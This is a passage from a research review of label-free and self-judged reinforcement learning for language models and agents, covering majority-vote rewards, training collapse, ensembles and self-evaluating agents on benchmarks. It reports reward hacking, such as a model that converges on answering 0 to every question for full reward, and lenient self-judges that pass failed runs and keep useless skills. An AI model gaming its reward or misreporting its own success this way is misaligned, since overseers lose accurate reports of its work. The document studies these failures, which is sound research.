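- Majority voting declined more slowly. So did self-certainty, a confidence reward that measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal.

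The same study tested whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes. The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average-logarithm confidence reward. The model's most probable answer went from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its answer, but whether that answer was correct did not change. The effect of training depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

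With majority voting and 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. In three repeats with different random seeds, every 512-problem run collapsed and no 32-problem run did. Repetition alone can't explain the collapses, because the model saw each of the 32 problems 600 times and each of the 512 problems fewer than 40 times.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512, measured by the divergence between each policy's output probabilities and those it started with. They recommend these rewards for test-time training, in which a model adapts to a small set of questions it is about to answer. Training on the 40 unlabelled problems of one competition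 set improved accuracy on that set and on a second one, without collapse.

### Three measures of a self-made reward

Sharpening describes what happens to a single question. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured how errors in the reward build up across training. They compared the reward r that each answer received with its true reward r*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

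reward noise = average of |r − r*|

They also compared r with r_self, the reward the answer would get from the samples of the policy that wrote it:

coupling = 1 − average of |r − r_self|

A coupling of 1 means that the policy's own samples fully determine its reward. Their last measure concerns the direction of the errors:

skew = (under-reward ÷ over-reward) − accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

Under-reward is the reward that right answers should have received but didn't, and over-reward is the reward that wrong answers received, both averaged over all samples. If errors were equally likely for right and wrong answers, the skew would be zero. A negative skew means that over-reward exceeds under-reward.

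In the worked example, majority voting wrongly rewards 40% of the samples and wrongly denies a reward to another 35%, so the noise is 0.75. Three steps later, the noise has risen to 0.93, while the coupling is 1 throughout.

The skew appears when we add a second question, on which 80% of the samples are correct and majority voting makes no errors. At the start, over-reward averages 0.20 across the two questions and under-reward averages 0.175, so the ratio of under-reward to over-reward is 0.88. Overall accuracy is 57.5%, so the ratio would be 1.35 if errors were independent of correctness. The skew is therefore −0.48. A majority-vote reward errs only on questions where the model is mostly wrong, so its mistakes fall disproportionately on wrong answers.

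A softer reward, which gives each answer its share of the samples instead of 1 or 0, can be more or less noisy than majority voting. In the first question, it lowers the noise from 0.75 to 0.45 if the remaining quarter of the samples agree on one other answer. But on the question where 80% of the samples are right, it raises the noise from 0 to 0.20 if the wrong samples all agree.

### Why rewarding wrong answers does more harm

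To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with true rewards they deliberately corrupted with noise. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond some level training collapsed. They then held the amount of noise constant and changed its direction. Accuracy was higher when most of the errors made the reward too low.

Their explanation is that under-reward weakens the push towards right answers, while over-reward makes the policy more likely to produce wrong ones. This seems incomplete, because withholding a reward can also push the policy in the wrong direction. In a GRPO group with four right and four wrong answers, failing to reward one right answer gives it a weight of −0.77, while instead rewarding one wrong answer gives that answer +0.77.

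Repeated sampling may explain the asymmetry. A wrong answer that is rewarded becomes more common, so it has more chances to be rewarded again. A right answer that is not rewarded becomes rarer, so the same error affects fewer samples.

Strong coupling sped up learning in the right direction on questions the model mostly got right, and in the wrong direction on the others. Tan and colleagues found that in ordinary label-free training, noise accumulated and the errors drifted towards over-reward. Written verdicts were less strongly coupled overall but could remain strongly coupled on wrong answers.

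### Coupling as self-preference without a reader

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, but model A usually answers 12 and model B usually answers 15. If the reward is based on a majority vote among a model's own samples, 12 is rewarded and 15 is rejected when A is trained, while the reverse happens when B is trained. Each model's typical mistake is rewarded under its own vote, while a comparable mistake by the other model is rejected. Studies of self-preference test for this pattern in written verdicts.

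The pattern arises because the same probabilities generate both the answers and the reward, not because any part of the process recognises an author or responds to a style. Hiding who wrote an answer or rewriting it in another style would change nothing, since a vote uses only the final answer. The closest proposed explanation of self-preference is shared error, in which a judge repeats the mistake it made when answering. Here the repetition is built in, because the policy's own attempts are the votes.

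Majority voting has one advantage over a written verdict because it can accept only one answer to each question. A lenient judge can accept every answer, even when the answers contradict one another. With voting, the average reward can approach 1 only if the sampled answers converge. A developer can detect this without labels by tracking how varied the answers are, but still can't tell whether they are converging on the truth.

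### Using a second policy to check the vote

If a policy's own samples confirm its mistakes, another policy's votes might expose them. Tan and colleagues built reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER) on this idea. It trains two policies together, and each gives eight answers to a question. Suppose one policy gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 30%, while the other gives them 10% and 70% of the time. On its own, the first policy would reward its mistake, but the right answer wins the pooled vote by 50% to 35%.

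RLER then mixes the hard and soft rewards:

reward = α × majority-vote reward + (1 − α) × share of the pooled samples

The weight α is the ensemble's confidence in its leading answer. If α is 0.5 in this example, the right answer gets a reward of 0.75 and the wrong one 0.175. In practice, the method also uses token probabilities to calculate α. When the ensemble is uncertain, the updates include fewer samples of the leading answer and more of the alternatives, which limits the damage if the leading answer is wrong. At the end, the researchers merge the two policies' weights into one model.

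They compared RLER with other methods by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of about 17,000 problems that He and colleagues used. The next table gives average results over six mathematics benchmarks, all scored against known answers:

| Training reward | Accuracy of a single attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| True labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |
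| Model's written verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of samples (soft reward) | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding (best earlier method) | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |

On average, RLER scored 1.4 percentage points below training on true labels, a relative gap of 3.6%. It did slightly better than true labels on two sets of AMC competition problems, but on the harder AIME 2024 it scored 23.3%, compared with 32.1% for true labels. An ensemble may help least where both policies are usually wrong.

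The last column shows a drawback of sharpening. After training with any of the label-free methods, including RLER, the model solved fewer problems within eight attempts than it had before. Training with true labels raised that number slightly. RLER made the model much more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it didn't widen the range of problems it could solve.

The ensemble also leaves a lot of error in the reward. On questions where its leading answer was wrong, the reward noise was 65.5% when training used all the samples and 50.5% with RLER's selection. The two policies must be similar enough for their weights to merge, so they probably share some mistakes that pooling can't remove.

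### How a wrong vote can still help

He and colleagues found that training on wrong majority answers can improve a model's accuracy, although the sharpening theorem suggests that it should always do harm. They picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong and trained it on those alone. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, but the model's accuracy on two sets of competition problems had gone up.

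Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. Each update combines the changes computed from many questions and applies them to the same weights. In the models they measured, with batches of 64 or more, a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and does damage only if the errors from many questions push the weights in a common direction.

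They split the majority-vote update into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − s) × true-label update + misdirection

The shrinkage, s, changes the size of the step but not its direction. Misdirection is the part of the step at right angles to the true-label update. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, their sum grows with the square root of the batch size, while the useful signal the questions share eventually grows in proportion to the batch size. Going from 100 to 400 questions then doubles the error but roughly quadruples the signal. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch doesn't help.

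To test this, Wilson and colleagues estimated the average direction of the updates under different rewards. An alignment of 1 means the same direction as true labels, 0 means an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. The results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base were:

| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Alignment with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
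| True labels with errors chosen by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True labels with errors chosen by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.90 |

When errors were chosen by length, the longest right answers lost their rewards and the shortest wrong ones received them. This shared pattern ruined the update, while random errors at the same rate left it intact. Majority voting behaved like the random errors, with an alignment of about 1 on all five models tested. Self-certainty did worse because it favours a particular kind of answer on every question.

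The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates with each reward. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a separate test set. After majority-vote training, its majority answer was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so what it learned from the training problems must have carried over.

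Training on true labels still worked better. On the full test set of 500 problems, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, and training on true labels raised it by 26.2. The gap was larger for the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Most of the gain from training on majority votes came from more consistent answers, as sharpening would predict.

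### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

Wilson and colleagues trained for only twenty updates of 256 questions, which cover less than a fifth of the 29,000 problems in their training set, while He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed after about four full passes. The two findings are therefore compatible, since majority voting can move training in the right direction at first and fail later. Wilson and colleagues found that its errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

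They expect errors to build up when training returns to the same questions many times. He and colleagues' 32-problem runs did exactly that and remained stable. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a reason why a larger set could be more dangerous. In Ding's mathematical model, each question has its own parameter, and all the questions also share one. The shared parameter could represent a preference for a particular number or format. The model's preference on one question then changes at this rate:

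rate of change ∝ (push from this question ÷ N) + λ² × (average push from all questions)

N is the number of questions and λ is the strength of the shared parameter. With more questions, training visits each one less often, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers. The shared parameter receives a push from every question and does not slow down. While the model is undecided on many questions, a small shared bias grows. Collapse occurs if that bias becomes strong enough to overturn individual answers before they settle, which gives a critical number of questions:

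critical N ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. With a small set, the model soon gives the same answer every time. Under GRPO, a group of identical answers has no effect on the weights, so training largely stops before a shared bias can take over.

In one of Ding's simulations, the majority was initially right on 80% of two-answer questions, and the threshold was about 536 questions. Above that threshold, the reward approached 1 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every question ended up with the same answer. The threshold depends on the chosen λ, so its closeness to the one in He and colleagues' experiments is not evidence for the theory.

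Ding also trained a small neural network to tell which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version built so that no shared change could shift all its answers in the same direction never collapsed. Adding a shared bias back made it collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. The best predictions of collapse made from the network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

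One remedy was to reward the network for keeping its answers balanced overall. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test the theory on pretrained language models.

### Which models can learn from their own votes

A language model has shown the kind of collapse that Ding describes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, all its samples gave 0 as the answer. On one question, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another, about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered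 0. Both answers earned the full reward because every other sample gave the same answer.

Increasing the batch size cannot average out this kind of shared error. The error also shows that the reward can damage the final answer while the reasoning remains sound, because the vote counts only the answer.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting worked only for Qwen2.5-Math models, which had extra training on mathematical text. It failed for other Qwen models and for Llama models, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. The successes reported by Tan and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues rely heavily on Qwen models, which may make label-free training look more dependable than it is. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

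Rahman and colleagues also replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer to each question. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, while Llama models got worse once 50% or more were corrupted. The researchers link the difference to whether a model's written reasoning supports its final answer. In mathematics, Llama often reached the right answer through reasoning that did not justify it, and its reward rose quickly while its performance on new problems improved little.

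Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and it then improved under reinforcement learning with majority voting. It did not improve when the fine-tuning used the same problems with only the final solutions. Further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning made the gains larger.

He and colleagues propose a way to find suitable models that uses less compute. They start majority-vote training and record when the share of rewards that match the true ones falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that point gained more from later training on true labels. He and colleagues describe the test as needing no labels, but finding that point requires comparing the rewards with known answers.

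Rahman and colleagues' experiments used outside information too. The worked examples that rescued Llama all had verified final answers. Before training, the researchers also used an answer key to select questions that the model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. This removed questions the model never solved, where a majority vote is most likely to be wrong. A developer with no answer key could not filter the questions this way.

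## Benchmark results of agents that judge themselves

Results from six recent systems suggest that written verdicts can raise agents' scores on multi-step tasks, such as using websites or repairing software. Four of the systems train the agent's weights, but none of these is known to rely only on the agent's own verdicts. *StraTA* and a method for software agents keep a reward for actual success. Two systems for operating computers and phones replace that reward with a model's verdict, but one uses a separate judge and the other's judge is unnamed. The remaining two systems come closest to pure self-judgement, but they leave the weights fixed.

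### Adding self-judgement to an outcome reward

In *StraTA*, the model writes a short strategy before it starts a task. After the attempt, it lists any steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task, and each listed step reduces the reward by 0.1 points. The main reward comes from the environment. It is 0 for failure and up to 1 for success, with more for faster completion.

A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters learned to complete 93.1% of the household tasks in ALFWorld and 84.2% of the shopping tasks in WebShop. Standard GRPO training brought the same model to 79.3% and 71.5%. That comparison overstates what self-judgement contributes, because *StraTA* also changes how the agent plans and explores. The researchers measured each part separately on a 3-billion-parameter model:

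| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies only | 79.0% | 64.0% |
| Strategies and self-judgement | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| More varied strategies | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| More varied strategies and self-judgement | 88.6% | 73.4% |

Self-judgement alone added 2.9 points on ALFWorld and 2.7 on WebShop. When combined with more varied strategies, it added 0.7 points on ALFWorld and 8.8 on WebShop. The WebShop gain of 8.8 points may be partly luck. As the variety of strategies increased in stages, WebShop success went from 66.7% to 56.6%, then to 69.1% and 73.4%. The ten-point dip suggests that separate training runs differ by much more than the reported spread of about one point.

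By training step 50, the agent's judgements of its own steps agreed with GPT-5.5's 90.1% of the time, up from 72.6% at the start. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 found fault with about 62% of the agent's steps at the start and 31% at step 50, so a judge that always gave the more common verdict would have agreed with it 62% of the time at the start and 69% at step 50. GPT-5.5 also checked 400 runs for cases where the agent pretended to follow the strategy without making progress, and confirmed none. The agreement figures cover only the first 50 of the 150 training steps.

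Raising the penalty for steps the model lists as faulty from 0.1 to 1 cut WebShop success from 73.4% to 61.8%. But even a small penalty can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group fails and the model lists a quarter of the steps as faulty, those steps get a weight of −1.7 and the others +0.6, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 1. The model's own judgement alone then determines what it learns from that group, unless some responses are too long or badly formatted, which carries separate penalties of up to 1 point.

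*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses self-judgement to train agents on their failed attempts. The agents, based on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, fix bugs in real software, and a test suite gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. If all eight attempts to fix a bug fail, the agent learns nothing from them under ordinary training. In the paper's method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the model being trained compares pairs of its failed attempts and picks the one that made more useful progress. It considers, for example, whether the agent looked in the relevant code and gathered evidence before editing. A formula turns these choices into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so a failed attempt always earns less than one that passes.

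The method also limits the judge's influence on the update. It subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward, but does not divide by the standard deviation. If the best of eight failed attempts gets +0.15, the worst gets −0.15 and the rest get 0, the best has a weight of 0.17. A single success among eight otherwise equal failures has a weight of 1. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so the weights would be 2.0 and 2.6, and the judge's top-ranked failure would count about three-quarters as much as a real success.

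The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with tests that check each repair. After 400 training steps, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% with self-judgement and 32.1% without it. After 270 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 35.5% with it and 34.4% without it. These differences are small, and the reported spreads cover repeated evaluations but not repeated training runs. A control that replaced self-judgement with random bonuses in the same range makes chance a less likely explanation. After 270 steps, the smaller model solved 33.2% with self-judgement, 31.0% without it and 30.9% with random bonuses.

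Self-judgement made training take about 20% longer. The extra time does not seem to explain the gain, since training for 270 steps with self-judgement gave better results than 400 steps without it. Ranking the successful attempts as well as the failed ones did not improve results further.

The self-judgement had outside help. Wu and colleagues relied on the tests and also showed the judge the correct repair for each training task, which the agent itself never saw. Some of the gain may therefore come from showing the judge the repair, and they report no experiment that withholds it.

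They also compared the policy's choices with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5, every ten training steps. Agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. Late in training, agreement declined somewhat, although the agent's benchmark results kept improving. The judge's weights changed along with the policy's, so its standards may have started to drift.

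### Replacing the outcome reward with a verdict

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained the agent UI-TARS without any true outcome reward. UI-TARS operates a computer by looking at screenshots. A separate model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was given only the instruction and the final screenshot and judged whether the agent had completed the task.

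The judge sometimes makes mistakes, so the researchers adjusted its verdicts:

corrected reward = (verdict − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

The judge's verdict is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If the judge accepts 10% of failures and rejects 30% of successes, the reward is 1.5 for an acceptance and −0.17 for a rejection. The average reward is then 1 for a real success and 0 for a real failure. Estimating the error rates required labelled outcomes on a separate third of the researchers' own tasks, so some external supervision remained.

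They trained a separate version of the agent for each operating system and tested it on a benchmark for that system:

| Training reward | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's verdict | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdict | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The judge's uncorrected verdicts raised success by an average of 7.5 points. The paper's results show a rise of 13.5 points on OSWorld with these verdicts, although its conclusion describes a slight decline. The judge did not score the benchmarks, so the gain could not have come merely from the agent learning to produce what the judge favors.

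The correction added another 5.1 points on average, which is harder to explain. For a single operating system, it only shifts and stretches the two possible rewards, so a wrongly accepted run still gets the same reward as a correctly accepted one, and more than a rejected one. As Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge, such a change should not matter in expectation, although it can affect how stable training is in practice. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, so chance could also account for some of the gain.

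The phone maker vivo also used a model's verdicts as the reward for BlueLM-GUI, an agent that operates phones. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes the judge only as a language model, so this can't count as evidence about self-judgement specifically. The judge divides each task into necessary sub-goals, and the reward combines progress with efficiency:

reward = ½ × (sub-goals reached ÷ sub-goals needed) + ½ × (sub-goals needed ÷ steps taken)

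An attempt that reaches three of four sub-goals in eight steps earns 0.375 for progress and 0.25 for efficiency. Taken literally, the formula could also reward an agent for giving up early, because taking fewer steps raises the efficiency score. The judge separately rates each step as necessary, useless or harmful.

BlueLM-GUI started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and first trained on recorded phone tasks, including expert-checked examples. Reinforcement learning on real phones then raised its success rate from 74.9% to 82.0% on MobileGUI-VBench-Basic, one of vivo's own benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on stored attempts instead gave 73.9%, so the gain depended on letting the agent act and see the consequences.

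A more careful judge improved the agent further. The original judge made one overall assessment and could accept a run if it met any one of several conditions. The new judge checked specific conditions against particular screenshots and required all of them to hold. It also repeated the process five times, which can remove random errors but not a mistake that the judge makes every time. The agent scored 77.4% on the harder MobileGUI-VBench when trained with the new judge and 72.5% with the old one. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them helped.

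Model judges also score vivo's benchmarks. A run counts as successful if all the judges accept it, and human experts settle disagreements. The experts therefore never see a failed run that every judge accepts. Zhou's experiments showed that training against one judge can produce errors that several others accept, so some of BlueLM-GUI's gain could come from failed runs counted as successes.

The finished agent also scored 84.9% on AndroidWorld, a public benchmark, compared with 71.1% for the model it started from. That improvement includes the effects of all the earlier training, and the developers don't report how much of it came from the judge.

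### Judging with fixed weights

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that receives no outside feedback while it works and whose weights stay unchanged. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, does the task as the Actor and checks the result as the Evaluator. Each role has its own editable instructions and stored procedures. The Actor makes six attempts at a task over three rounds. After each round, the Evaluator inspects the results with tools, for example by reading the cells of a spreadsheet instead of only checking its headings.

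The system uses these findings to choose which attempt to submit and to suggest changes to the Actor's and Evaluator's instructions. It adopts a new Evaluator only if the same model, acting as a reviewer, prefers the new Evaluator's report regardless of the order in which the reports are presented. It adopts new Actor instructions only if an attempt made with them beats the alternatives. It discards all the changes before the next task.

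The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks. AutomationBench has 600 office tasks and checks the saved state of the applications. τ³ Banking has 97 customer-service tasks and checks the final database and the agent's communication with the customer. GDPval asks for professional documents, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded 133 tasks using official criteria and experts' work.

| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval |
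|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six, chosen by the initial Evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine, using its own judgement | 31.8% | 41.2% | 78.0% |
| Best other method without outside feedback | 33.7% | 45.4% | 80.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine, using benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Verify by Doing beat the best other method without outside feedback by 3.3, 4.1 and 2.3 points on the three benchmarks. Each gain is roughly two standard errors, with three runs per method. The method also came first on all three with a different model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

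Better judging seems to explain much of the improvement. One test on AutomationBench used six fixed attempts at each task and changed only the Evaluator that chose among them. The final Evaluator's choices succeeded 35.8% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the initial one. This 4.6-point gain is most of Verify by Doing's 5.8-point lead over the best-of-six baseline. Preventing the Evaluator from making new inspections with tools lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points on the three benchmarks.

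The Evaluator still made mistakes. In one finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failed attempt. The system also adopted about 11% of the proposed Actor changes that had made the results worse.

In the two rows for the Huxley–Gödel Machine, a method that searches for better agent instructions, using the benchmark's scores instead of the model's own judgement raised results by 10.8, 15.2 and 5.6 points. The higher results are more an upper limit than a realistic alternative, because the method chose its answers using the scores of the test tasks themselves. Verify by Doing came within 5.6, 6.9 and 1.2 points of this limit. Lin and colleagues did not run Verify by Doing with benchmark scores, so it is unknown how much relying on self-judgement lowers that method's results.

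*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent carry lessons from one task to the next. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the same model judges the attempts. The model writes a reflection on each failure and on each success it judges to be lucky. It then compares the attempts, writes a lesson that includes when to apply it, and checks the lesson against those already in memory. The agent can retrieve the lesson in later tasks.

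On SWE-bench Verified, the judge sees the reported bug, the agent's actions and the proposed fix, but not the correct fix or the test results. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 81.5% of the problems without memory and 88.5% with Hippo. Three other models gained between 7.4 and 8.1 percentage points. The official tests scored every attempt, so the gains are real, and the learning loop used no outside labels.

Self-judged memory doesn't always help this much. ReasoningBank, an earlier memory method, reached only 82.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On a longer sequence of software tasks, ReasoningBank and another earlier method eventually did worse than an agent with no memory. Song and colleagues suggest that these methods may have overrated flawed attempts and then repeatedly retrieved the wrong lessons. Hippo's ability to replace old lessons seems to matter. After 400 tasks, it solved 82% of a set of unseen problems,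 compared with 66% for a version that could only add lessons.

### What a written diagnosis adds to a label

Hippo's judge had much more outside help on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, where it received both the official result and the reference answer. It could not change the result, but it could assess whether a success was deserved and diagnose why an attempt had failed. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with official pass or fail labels, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points across five websites. This shows that labels with a diagnosis are more useful than labels alone, but not that a model's own judgement can beat external supervision.

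A diagnosis can identify a success that the agent did not earn. For some WebArena tasks, the correct response is that no matching item exists, and the official checker may accept an empty answer. In one case, the agent passed after taking a single action, leaving a necessary check unfinished and giving no answer. Given only the success label, the memory system would treat this attempt as a good example to copy.

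The judge marked 412 of 7,937 accepted attempts as lucky, and 345 of those had no final answer. Two people reviewed 200 accepted attempts, half of which the judge had marked as lucky. Both gave the same clear verdict on 194, and the judge agreed with them on 183. When the judge was removed, success fell most on the map website, which also had the most lucky successes.

A diagnosis can also explain how to avoid a failure, which a pass or fail label doesn't do. In one task, the agent had to create a private project on GitLab, a site for managing software, and add two people. Only one of eight attempts succeeded. The reflections included a warning that a link inviting users to add team members led to documentation, not to the membership page. Hippo stored this warning with steps for checking that both people had joined. On four similar tasks, the agent without memory failed all eight attempts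 at each, while the agent with this lesson succeeded every time.

Some of the benefit on WebArena may have come from the reference answers, because a written diagnosis can include details from the correct answer and a pass or fail label can't. The experiment did not separate this effect from the benefit of explaining the agent's mistakes.

When developers train a model's weights, they usually reduce its diagnosis to numbers. *StraTA* records only which steps the model criticised, and Wu and colleagues record only which attempt it preferred and how strongly. An agent with fixed weights can instead keep the explanation and read it before the next attempt.

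### The results side by side

The table gives the comparison that best isolates each system's use of a model's judgement. Gains are in percentage points.

| System | Base model | Judge | Outside information used | Benchmark and scorer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StraTA* | Qwen2.5-3B | The policy | Reward for success | ALFWorld and WebShop, scored by the environments | 2.9 and 2.7 over the same method without self-judgement |
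| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | The policy | Test results and correct repairs | SWE-bench Verified, scored by tests | 2.6 over training on test results alone |
| Sumyk and Kosovan | UI-TARS | Separate model, Qwen2-VL-7B | Labels for estimating the judge's error rates | macOSWorld, Windows Agent Arena and OSWorld, scored against true outcomes | 11.9, 11.1 and 14.9 over the starting agent |
| *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Unnamed language model | Expert-checked examples from earlier training | MobileGUI-VBench-Basic, scored by model judges and experts | 7.1 over the agent before reinforcement learning |
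| Lin and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same model | No outcome labels | AutomationBench and τ³ Banking, scored by their official checks; GDPval, scored by GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.3, 4.1 and 2.3 over the best other method without outside feedback |
| Song and colleagues, software tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same model | No outcome labels | SWE-bench Verified, scored by tests | 7.0 over no memory |
| Song and colleagues, web tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same model | Official results and reference answers | WebArena, scored by its official checker | 8.7 over no memory |

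The gains aren't directly comparable because the baselines differ. Sumyk and Kosovan compare their agent with one that had no further training, while Wu and colleagues compare theirs with one that had already learned from test results.

The best evidence for self-judgement comes from the two fixed-weight systems, Verify by Doing and Hippo, when they worked without outcome labels. Their results don't show that training on the same judgements would be safe. Verify by Doing discards its changes after each task and Hippo can delete a bad lesson, but a mistaken change to the weights is much harder to reverse.

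None of these studies compares training an agent on its own verdicts with training the same agent on the true outcomes of the same tasks. Zhou made that comparison for short mathematics answers, and training on the model's own verdicts did not improve accuracy. For longer tasks, *StraTA* and the study by Wu and colleagues have no run with self-judgement alone, while Sumyk and Kosovan's study and the BlueLM-GUI study have no run with the true outcome as the reward. Song and colleagues did not test how much more Hippo would gain on SWE-bench Verified if its judge could see the test results.

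## Agents that judge their own skills and declare their own success

An agent that stores its lessons as text can delete a bad one, as Hippo does, but it first needs evidence that the lesson is bad. If the agent also judges whether its own tasks succeeded, and judges too leniently, it can keep a bad lesson indefinitely.

### How an agent keeps and retires skills

Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, reviewed 124 papers on skill libraries and described a common cycle in which agents collect evidence from their work, propose skills, check them, retrieve them for later tasks, and repair or remove stale ones. The evidence can come from tests, real-world measurements or, as *EASE* (2026) allows, the agent's own assessment. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their skills without any feedback.

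Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, built a version of this cycle around Claude Opus 4.7 with its weights fixed. Each round has five steps:

1. The model picks one stored skill for a task, or none.
2. It attempts the task with the skill's text in its prompt.
3. Tests decide whether the attempt passed, and a log records the result next to the skill's name.
4. The model labels each failure with a short description of what went wrong. When at least three recent failures share a description, it can write a new skill for avoiding that mistake.
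5. A fixed rule retires skills with poor records. The library holds at most 50 active skills, so a new one may also push out the skill with the lowest score.

The rule in the last step uses a simple score:

contribution score = (passes − failures) ÷ trials

It retires a skill that has at least 100 trials and a score of −0.10 or lower. With exactly 100 trials, that means 45 passes or fewer.

The system worked well when tests supplied the verdicts. Zhang, Cui and colleagues used 100 difficult MBPP+ problems, 60 for learning and 40 for testing. The model solved 25.8% of the test problems before it had any skills and averaged 58.4% over the last ten of 100 rounds. In a control without skills, its success rate barely changed. The model wrote about 152 skills in a typical run, and 89 of them were later withdrawn.

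A coding agent with the same kind of library rose from 65% to a peak of 87% on difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks within 20 rounds. The peak overstates the improvement because it is the best of many noisy results. Even the MBPP+ control without skills rose from 28.3% to a peak of 37.5%.

The researchers call retirement essential, but their evidence for this is indirect, because none of their experiments switched it off. They did test a harsher rule, which retired any skill that had passed no more than half of at least 20 trials, and the whole gain disappeared. This shows that retiring skills too readily does harm, but not how much harm comes from never retiring them.

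### How false passes hide a bad skill

Now suppose that a judge replaces the tests, and that the agent succeeds only 20% of the time when it uses a certain skill. In 100 trials it succeeds 20 times and fails 80 times. The table shows the expected record under three graders:

| Grader | Successes passed | Failures passed | Total passes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 20 | 0 | 20 | −0.60 | Retired |
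| Reverses 40% of all verdicts at random | 12 | 32 | 44 | −0.12 | Retired |
| Passes every success and 40% of failures | 20 | 32 | 52 | +0.04 | Kept |

The last grader makes fewer mistakes than the random one, yet it is the only one under which the skill is kept. Random errors in both directions partly cancel, and they move every skill's pass rate towards 50% without raising a bad skill's rate above it. False passes only raise the rate. Here the observed pass rate is 52%, and more trials would only make that estimate more precise. The rule would retire this skill only if the judge accepted no more than 25 of the 80 failures, or about 31%. If the judge accepts more than 45% of failures, then in the long run the rule will keep even a skill that never works.

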